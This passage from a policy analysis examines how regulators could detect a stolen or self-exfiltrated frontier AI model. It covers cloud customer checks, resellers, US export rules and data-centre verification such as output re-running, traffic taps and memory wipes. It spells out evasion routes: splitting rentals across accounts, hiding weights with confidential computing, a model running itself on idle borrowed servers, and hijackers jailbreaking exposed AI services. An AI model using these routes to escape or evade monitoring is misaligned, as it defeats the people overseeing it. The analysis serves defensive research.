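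To catch one running copy, a check would have to apply to a single server, and it should count memory, for the same reasons as a registration limit. It would also have to happen before the rental begins, because a check triggered by spending could come too late. Banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and a renter of 16 H100s would take a little over five days to spend that much. By then the chips could have run 150 attempts.

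### Splitting the order

Egan and Heim expected customers to evade the threshold by "structuring", a term from banking. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller sums to avoid the reports, and Congress made that a crime. A developer could likewise split a large project among several accounts.

Splitting chips across accounts is awkward for training, because developers want one big cluster with fast connections. Heim and Egan note that in 2023 anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. Separate copies of a finished model don't need such a cluster, so the 560 chips for the attack campaign can be split across 35 accounts of 16 chips each, at 35 providers in 20 countries, and work as well as they would in one building.

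Egan and Heim suggest that cloud providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which two companies can find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. American competition law might restrict this, although the authorities have accepted that companies may share information about cyber threats. The method would detect a thief who rents from two providers under the same name, but not one who uses a different name with each.

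Heim and Egan also propose that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much computing each region rents below the threshold. These figures might reveal a national effort to get around the limit, but they would not reveal 560 chips. The campaign could also make about 180,000 attempts in the six months between collections.

Splitting does take the thief more work and money if every account needs a separate company, beneficial owner and payment method. Each false identity is also a chance to make a mistake. So a low threshold would probably stop careless groups from growing, even if it could not stop them from renting their first 16 chips.

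### Resellers and providers outside the agreement

The company that owns the chips often does not deal with the person who uses them. It may rent a thousand chips to a reseller, which rents a hundred of them to a software company, which sells access to its own customers. If only the owner checks its customers, it will find a respectable reseller and not check who uses the chips. The October 2023 order therefore also called for rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers.

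Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows how much an intermediary in such a chain can do before regulators act. It served Chinese companies with chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Department agents had investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and drew close scrutiny, but a reseller with 16 spare chips would draw none.

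Each reseller should therefore have to check its own customers and pass the results up the chain, and the owner should lose its licences if it keeps supplying a reseller that does not. This adds paperwork for every company in the chain, but without it the check on the owner's direct customer is nearly useless.

Providers in states outside the agreement have no duty to check their customers. Heim and Egan worry that strict American rules would drive customers to such places, and that cloud companies might transfer ownership of their foreign data centres to escape the rules. They respond that the United States can withhold chips from countries that refuse to cooperate. This threat would be stronger under a pause regime that controls chip production, because a provider outside the agreement could not easily replace its chips. It could still rent out the ones it already has, and servers in a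 country that admits no inspectors would suit a gang as well as servers in Virginia, as long as the connection is reliable.

### The burden of checking everyone who rents a server

Egan and Heim avoided a low threshold because, they write, monitoring the computing behind all AI models would produce too much information to be useful and would heavily burden the industry. Their scheme would have affected a handful of companies that could easily afford it.

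Checking customers at the lower threshold would cost cloud providers roughly $150 million a year. This assumes that customers rent a tenth of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips in groups of 16, which makes about 126,000 customers at any one time. If half of them are new each month, providers would have to check about 760,000 a year, at $200 per check. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, so the cloud industry could bear this cost.

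A $200 check would burden small customers most. For someone who rents 16 H100s for a month, it would add a third of one percent to the bill. A student who rents one eight-chip server for an afternoon pays $160 for the chips, so the check would more than double the price. The student might also have to wait days for approval. One remedy would be for every provider to accept the same check, renewed once a year. But somebody would then have to keep a list of nearly everyone who does serious work with AI, and that list would be an attractive target for theft.

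Egan and Heim suggest a light check for every cloud customer and a full one above the threshold. A backstop could use the same tiers with a lower threshold. Customers renting a single server would provide an identity document and a traceable payment, and those renting more would also disclose their beneficial owners, purpose and any sublets. A criminal with a stolen identity would pass the light check, but the police would still have a payment to trace.

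Reports of suspicion would be the hardest part to make useful. If ten of the 126,000 renters were running a stolen model, and a provider's warning signs picked out all ten and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, the authorities would get about 1,270 reports, more than 99% of them about innocent people. Investigators could work through that many cases, but providers could not reasonably shut off every customer they reported, so a thief might keep running the model for weeks before investigators reached the case.

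### What a provider can see

Providers know how many chips each customer rents, of what type, for how long and with what connections, because they need this for the bill. They can also measure network traffic. Heim and Egan describe how such signs distinguish training from inference:

- Training keeps a large number of chips exchanging data at high speed, often in a regular rhythm, while little leaves the cluster.
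- Inference needs fast connections only within small groups of chips. It sends out a steady stream of text, often to many different addresses, and may slow down at night when customers are asleep.

These signs were meant to find training runs, and they might do that well. They do not help find a stolen model, because running one looks the same as running any other model, which thousands of lawful businesses do every day. If a gang's agents attack company networks directly from the rented server, the provider can see connections to hundreds of unrelated firms. That is better evidence than anything about the chips, but the gang can hide it by sending the traffic through other machines. A group that uses the model to ask questions about a pathogen sends almost no traffic.

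Could the provider look inside? On an ordinary rented server, it often could, because it controls the machine underneath the customer's software and may be able to read the disks. Egan and Heim say that the confidentiality clauses in cloud contracts forbid this, and they expect a backlash if the law overrode them. They compare it to the FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016 over access to a phone. Even a provider with permission to look would need a reference copy to recognise the stolen model. (Technical tests of what a data centre is running are a separate matter, and work better with inspectors and a cooperative operator.)

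Confidential computing almost entirely prevents a cloud provider from seeing what a customer is running. Developers can use trusted execution environments to hide their weights from the provider, and a thief can hide a stolen copy the same way. The thief could rent H100s with confidential computing turned on and use remote attestation to confirm that nobody can read the memory before loading the model. The provider would still know how many chips were rented, for how many hours, and the volume of traffic, but little else.

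A backstop that relies on encrypted weights needs confidential computing, so banning it would be a poor response. A provider could instead offer it only to customers who have passed the full check. The provider could also require its own attestation of the software a customer runs, though a standard program for running models would look the same whichever model it loaded. Egan and Heim mention "proof of inference", which might one day let customers show what they used the chips for without revealing their data. In 2023 nobody had explored it.

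### The law in December 2026

For years, American export law did not cover rented computing. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that providing computing power is not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the best AI chips could apparently rent them in nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips.

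| Measure | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of January 2021 | Identity checks on cloud accounts | Order stands, but the rules to apply it are apparently unfinished |
| Executive order of October 2023 | Reports of foreign customers who train very large models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Licences for chips and for closed model weights | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 |
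| Remote Access Security Act | Clear authority to control rented computing | Passed by the House, not law |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve certain countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The identity check began as a measure against hackers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify and record who opens an account. The department proposed rules in January 2024 that combined this requirement with the reporting duty from President Biden's order on AI, but appears never to have finalized them. Trump's order is still in force and Biden's is not, according to a presidential notice on govinfo. A US administration might therefore be able to introduce basic identity checks without a new law.

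The AI Diffusion Rule was the only one of these measures to deal with weights directly. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it added advanced closed models to the list of items that need an export licence and included guidance on warning signs. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. In the guidance that replaced it, BIS told suppliers to be suspicious of data centres that train models for companies based in China, and training was again the only concern. The weights control was removed altogether in November 2026, so American export rules no longer treat a frontier model's weights as a controlled item in their own right, though stealing them is still a crime.

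The Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). It would let BIS control access to a restricted chip over a network as it controls shipments of that chip. The bill leaves BIS to decide which chips, countries and uses to cover, and imposes no restrictions itself, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were also trying to use the annual defence bill to permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

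A BIS rule of November 2026 applies to foreign data centres that serve companies based in Macau, China or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. Several of its features would suit a backstop. It covers access through intermediaries, adds up capacity across data centres that share work, and continues to apply after the chips arrive. According to National Law Review, BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the exporter counts as knowing about a violation if the data centre cannot or will not say who its customers are. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

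The rule applies to inference too, because it is based on the amount of computing capacity, regardless of how the customer uses it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers who use rented chips to supply models to companies in the listed countries. The only exempt use is recommending products or content, as an online shop does.

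For an escaped model, the larger problem is that the rule depends on the customer's nationality. A criminal group in Europe or the United States could rent ten times the limit, and the rule would not require anyone to identify it. The rule may also not last. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it, since BIS itself had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers.

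Neither the European Union nor China seems to have a comparable rule for rented AI chips. The EU's AI Act also uses a training threshold, but it places duties on the companies that develop models. Chinese law makes many online services check their users' real names, which identifies the account holder but not the model running on the chips. So at the end of 2026, no major government appears to require cloud providers to check everyone, anywhere, who rents enough memory to run a frontier model, which is the check a backstop would need.

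### Using other people's machines

An AI system acting for itself would have more trouble with identity checks than the other three users. In a footnote, Egan and Heim suggest that providers make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that a model trying to copy itself could not open an account. But a model that broke into a machine someone else had already paid for would not face these checks.

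Criminals already do something similar. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an attack tool that looks for AI services left open on the internet and uses them to plan break-ins. The tool's operators had sent their full instructions to a decoy that Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the model was to scan for targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person.

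The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for models, attempts to use stolen access keys, and probes for exposed configuration files, so the total measures how many people are looking, not how many attacks succeed. The targets include companies' own model servers, hastily built internal test systems, and gateways to paid accounts with commercial developers. In every case the victim pays for the computing, and any account the developer bans belongs to the victim.

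These are thefts of access to models that were already running. Nobody in Symantec's account ran stolen weights on seized chips. The difference matters for a backstop because running a stolen model on a seized server avoids two obstacles to hijacking a commercial one. The hijacker has to get past the commercial model's safeguards, and these attackers needed an elaborate jailbreak to do that. The developer can also notice the abuse and shut it down.

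Still, the attackers also tried to run their own software on other people's machines. A day after the first prompt, the decoy received a request to decode a script for installing a cryptocurrency mining program, apparently written for security camera servers. Even weak machines are useful for mining because the work splits into small independent pieces. A large model is harder to split. At 4 bits, Large 4 takes up about 610 GB, or 10 GB per layer if it has 61 layers, and a typical camera server could not hold even one layer.

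A hijacker with stolen weights would therefore want real AI servers, such as a company's own model server. The hijacker would need control of the machine, not just the ability to send it questions, as well as room for about a terabyte of weights and an owner who does not notice. Using stolen passwords to a large customer's cloud account may be easier, because the customer has already passed every check and the hijacker can order new chips in its name. The provider's best chance of catching this is to watch for orders that do not fit the customer's stated project, which is the fourth duty on Egan and Heim's list. If a software firm suddenly rents 16 more H100s, the provider should call the firm at a number it gave before the order.

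When a company owns its machines, only the company can monitor them. If its chips are busy around the clock, it would quickly notice an escaped model using them, because its own work would slow down. But if a university laboratory's 16 H100s stand idle for ten hours every night, an escaped model could use them for that time, long enough for about 12 attempted attacks, without the laboratory noticing.

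## Checking what declared data centres are running

A state inside the agreement that has stolen a model can run it in its own declared data centres, where the regime already allows inference, so it doesn't need to borrow idle servers at night. Suppose the state has 100,000 H100s and uses 1% of them for this. Those 1,000 chips can run 12 copies of a 5-trillion-parameter model, which together can attempt about 360 network attacks a day. Inspectors know where the chips are and who owns them, but they also have to find out which model the chips are running.

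Researchers designed most of the proposed checks to catch training. Distinguishing training from inference doesn't help find a stolen model, because the lawful model and the stolen one are both doing inference. A LessWrong post on proving that chips do only inference, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, explicitly sets aside the possibility that the model is already dangerous. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for an agreement between rival states, concludes that distinguishing training from inference reveals too little. Under this design, the evidence would have to identify every forward pass, meaning each run of a model's calculations.

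*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the links between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues were considering rules on computations that use thousands of chips for months, but one copy of the stolen model needs only 80 chips.

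### A list of permitted models

Inspectors first need a list of the models that are allowed to run, with a fingerprint of each one's weights. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint, so a developer can register a model without showing it to a rival.

A model can have several legitimate versions, which complicates checking. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports a pilot in which legitimate compression of one model produced three different files, depending on the computing environment. None matched the file the publisher had released. The register therefore needs a separate fingerprint for every file that a data centre loads, and a record of how the developer made each one.

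Inspectors can check a compressed file by repeating the compression on a random sample of its blocks. If the file has N blocks, m of them are wrong and the inspectors check k, the chance of finding a wrong one is 1 − C(N−m, k) ÷ C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a file of a million blocks has one wrong block and inspectors check 1,000, the chance is only 0.1%. But nearly every block of a different model would be wrong, so a few checks would expose it.

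A state might instead register the stolen model as its own. The regime could close the register to new models on the day the pause begins, which would shut out any model stolen later. To detect earlier thefts, it could ask for each model's training history. The draft design suggests that developers submit fingerprints of their saved checkpoints and training data during training. A thief would not have these fingerprints, but neither would many honest developers for models they trained before the rule existed.

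### Re-running a sample of the outputs

To check whether the state's chips really run the models on its declared list, inspectors can re-run some of the work. The state keeps a record of every prompt, answer and setting. Inspectors pick some records at random, run the declared model on the same prompts using a computer they trust, and compare the answers. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the computer already has the full text and can process all its tokens in parallel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in speed at 3 to 10 times.

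Even when a data centre is honest, though, running the same model on the same prompt again doesn't always give the same answer. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different answers.

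Their method measures how far apart the two answers are. Models usually pick each token partly at random, often by adding a random number to every possible token's score and taking the token with the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed, the number used to generate all the random ones, can repeat the choice. The inspectors' computer recalculates the totals and subtracts the total for the token the state reported from the highest total. If the totals are 8.31 and 8.30, rounding could easily have swapped their order, but if they are 8.3 and 5.1, the state probably ran something else.

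Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they could tell a 4-bit version of a model from the full version almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one of the three models, the method could not reliably detect the smallest changes when the honest answers came from a mixture of chip types, but it could when the inspectors used the same hardware as the operator. The researchers did not test swapping in a completely different model, which should be easier to detect because a 4-bit copy is much closer to the original than another frontier model would be.

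Other methods compare the model's internal calculations and need far fewer tokens. TOPLOC, which Hagemann (2025) helped develop, had no false alarms and no misses in its developers' own tests, although Karvonen and colleagues found that it performed poorly on small changes such as compression. The more serious limit is that a matching calculation proves only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

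Rinberg and colleagues studied a related danger, that a compromised server could hide other data inside ordinary answers. On a 30-billion-parameter model, their check limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. Smuggling out a 1 TB model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. For a million re-checked tokens, the first rate means fewer than 10,000 false alarms and the second means about 100.

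In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four models and found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatched token. When they raised an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' rule classed as dangerous, nearly every honest series of 250 answers triggered a false alarm.

Their alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by 1 + λ(A − q). A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much each answer changes the score. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and an ordinary one halves it, so four suspicious answers in a row raise it from 1 to more than 900. If the work is honest, the score does not rise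 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for a bad estimate of q limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

This version raised no false alarms in the tests. It always caught a simple attacker, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Against a better-informed attacker who leaked data slowly, the results ranged from certain detection to no detection, depending on the model and the rate of leakage. A state that runs its own data centre would be a better-informed attacker.

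### The chance of detection in a month

Suppose again that 1% of the state's chips run an undeclared model. Each check picks a random chip and a random moment, and the state has to hand over whatever that chip was producing. If p is the undeclared share of capacity and n is the number of checks, the chance that at least one check detects the undeclared model is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This assumes that the state can't keep undeclared work out of the sample, and that the comparison always recognises it.

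| Undeclared share of 100,000 H100s | 100 checks a month | 1,000 checks | 20,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (1,000 chips) | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% (100 chips) | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.016% (16 chips, one copy of Mistral Large 4) | 2% | 15% | 96% |

The number of checks matters much more than the share of the work they cover. If all the chips ran models like Large 4 and an average answer had 1,000 tokens, the data centre would produce about 80 billion answers a month, so 1,000 checks would cover one answer in 80 million. 16 H100s could process even 20,000 checks in about six minutes.

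Inspectors should sample chips at particular moments rather than sample answers. A 5-trillion-parameter model generates text more slowly per chip than a smaller model, so if it ran on 1% of a data centre's chips, it would produce only about 0.2% of the answers. A random sample of 1,000 answers would then catch it 86% of the time.

False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. If the comparison wrongly flags 1% of honest work, 1,000 checks give about ten false alarms and ten real ones. With a single hidden copy and 20,000 checks, there would be 200 false alarms and three real ones. A second, stricter test on longer answers should remove most of the false alarms, because rounding rarely causes large mismatches. The two governments would still have to agree beforehand on how to handle the remaining mismatches. The draft design proposes steps of disclosure and investigation that end in a finding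 of either a fault or a deliberate violation. Without such steps, a cheating state could blame every mismatch on a faulty chip.

A model that already works could also do harm in less than a month. At 1,000 checks a month, inspectors would take about three days on average to check one of the 1,000 chips running it, and in that time the model could attempt nearly 1,100 attacks. At 300 checks a day, they would have a 95% chance of checking one of those chips on the first day.

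### Taps on network traffic

If the state can leave the stolen model's answers out of its records, inspectors have no chance of detecting the model, however many checks they make. They therefore need their own evidence of everything that enters and leaves the building.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It would fingerprint all the traffic and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the state kept the traffic itself. When the inspectors challenged a record, the state would have to produce data that matched the fingerprint. An optical splitter would let the state see exactly what the inspectors received. In the paper's calculations, 3,200 random challenges would reveal misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence.

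Taps are well suited to detecting a stolen model, because the model is of little use until its text leaves the building. Their weakness is that re-running can't rule out some hidden data, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out 40 megabits of hidden data a second, enough for about 1.25 million tokens of text. If 1% of those chips ran Large 4, they would produce half that much text, so the hidden data could carry all of it.

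Better reproducibility would shrink the gap. Cankaya and colleagues point to software that gives identical results every time on the same hardware, and to DeepSeek's claim that its version loses very little speed. A regime could require large data centres to use such software. In his 2026 analysis, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Joshua Clymer calls for keeping hidden capacity below 0.01% of output. On the same cluster, that would still allow about as much text as four copies of Large 4 produce in ordinary conversation, which would be far too little for a nationwide service but plenty for help with a pathogen.

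### Proof of what the memory holds

Memory is the hardest place to hide a stolen model, because the model takes up so much of it. Clymer describes a test in which the chips fill their memory with random-looking data that takes some computation to generate. The inspectors then ask for randomly chosen pieces. A chip that has kept something else in memory has to generate the missing pieces, so it answers later than one that has stored all the data. The test also erases whatever was in memory before, so the state then reloads a permitted model from an approved store over a fast link.

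All other traffic to the rack would pass through a slow link. Clymer suggests a limit of 100 KB a second, based on Google's traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month spread over roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. That works out to about 6,000 tokens, or 20 KB, a second for a rack of about 100 H100-equivalents. Anyone restoring a forbidden model after a wipe would have to send it over this link.

The table assumes a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each, or 19,200 GB in all. The last row is Clymer's example of a small piece of a model being trained in secret.

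| Model | Size | Share of the rack's memory | Time to reload at 100 KB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 5,000 GB | 26% | 19 months |
| Large 4, 8 bits | 1,050 GB | 5.5% | 4 months |
| Large 4, 4 bits | 610 GB | 3.2% | 71 days |
| Distilled model, 32 billion parameters, 8 bits | 32 GB | 0.17% | 3.7 days |
| Piece of a model in training | 3 GB | 0.016% | 8 hours |

Clymer calls memory wipes "maybe impractical", because stopping secret training requires wiping more than 99.99% of a rack's memory every few minutes. The table suggests that a large stolen model would be much easier to stop. A monthly wipe that accounted for 98% of the memory would keep even the 4-bit version of Large 4 off the rack, though it would not stop a distilled model.

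However, the wipe has to cover all the storage in the rack. One ordinary disk can hold Large 4, so inspectors would also have to remove or wipe the disks. Clymer warns that some memory inside the hardware may be hard to inspect. Checks on a rack in normal use are less conclusive than a wipe because the amount of memory used by conversations changes from minute to minute.

### Counting chip time and measuring power

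Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This makes sense for training, which needs millions of chip-hours, but one attempted network attack with Large 4 needs about 13. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours a month, so if its accounts were off by 0.1%, the missing hours would allow 5,400 attempts. Clymer's target for slowing training is to account for more than 95% of the computing. The other 5% of this data centre's computing could run 62 copies of a 5-trillion-parameter model.

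Power meters are even less precise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work ran, so inspectors would still have to recompute outputs. The operator also controls the clock speeds, number formats and idle periods that determine how much power a given calculation uses.

Classifiers that judge the type of work from such measurements face the same difficulty. Scher and Thiergart think these classifiers would probably struggle against a state trying to fool them, though temporary access to the code might help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 and cites a dataset that includes training hidden inside declared inference. A stolen model hidden among lawful ones would be harder to detect than hidden training, particularly if its size and design were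 similar to theirs.

Scher and Thiergart mention a different kind of classifier, which reads the text, like the filters AI companies use to catch abuse. Such a filter would have to read everyone's conversations, but it might recognise an attack on a foreign network whichever model wrote it. It would also cover the misuse of permitted models, which is the hardest violation to detect according to the draft design.

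### Inspectors on site

All of these checks depend on inspectors in the building, who have to make sure that no cable bypasses the taps, nobody carries out a disk, and the chips in the racks match the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. It cites a separate assessment that the most thorough audits, which include short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

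An inspector who walks past a rack can't see which model is loaded. Interviews may reveal more. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple. They say the value of interviews depends on whether interviewees can lie undetected, and the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A few trusted engineers could be enough to load a different model on 80 chips in a building where everyone else is doing lawful work.

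### Privacy and military secrecy

Re-running an answer requires the prompt and the model's weights. No state will give these to a rival, or willingly give them to a shared checking centre that thieves could target. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this tension between transparency and security among the main challenges, along with the burden of proving that something did not happen.

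The draft design would keep the secrets inside the monitored facility. A sealed computer with no outside connection would re-run the chosen records and release only an agreed result, such as "match" or "no match". The inspectors would have to trust it to be accurate, and the state would have to trust it not to leak secrets. The design relies on redundant hardware, physical guards and strict limits on outgoing data, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. The target cost is under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1%.

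Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually offer another way to check, because they let a state show that a registered model produced an answer without revealing the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that, for a model with 70 billion parameters, proving one inference took 13.9 hours and checking the proof took 46 seconds. That is too slow for proving every answer but might be fast enough for a sample. One machine could produce about 52 proofs a month, which would give a 41% chance of catching undeclared use if it made up 1% of answers. Ten machines would raise the chance to over 99%. Frontier models are much larger and would take longer. The proof also covers a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, so the state would presumably have to use that version routinely.

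Military computing is the hardest case. A cheating state would run a stolen model in the buildings it least wants foreigners to enter. If the agreement exempted 5% of the 100,000 chips for military work, the exempt chips could run the same 62 copies, and sampling elsewhere would not find them. A government might accept memory wipes in a military data centre more readily than re-runs, because wipes don't reveal prompts. But the government would still have to say which models its forces use and let inspectors near the racks. I expect many governments would refuse, and an agreement might have to exempt a small, counted number of military chips.

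### Whether the checks could be ready in time

Clymer first wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had demonstrated any of the stricter checks at the level needed to slow training, and that their feasibility was an open question. After further discussions, he added that developing them at short notice was feasible and that some prototypes would probably exist within a few months. He thinks governments could install speed limits on links within a year and could probably re-run outputs by then. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

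There are good reasons for doubt. Clymer's later view is a forecast, and Cankaya and colleagues say their design still needs testing in practice. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research, although physical access could often replace missing technology.

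For a large stolen model, a crude system of guards, regular memory wipes and a few hundred re-runs a day might be enough at first. Much of this could plausibly exist within a year if both governments wanted it. The system would miss distilled models and anything in an exempt military site, and it would come late for a model the state had already loaded. In a year without checks, the 1,000 chips could support about 130,000 attempted attacks.
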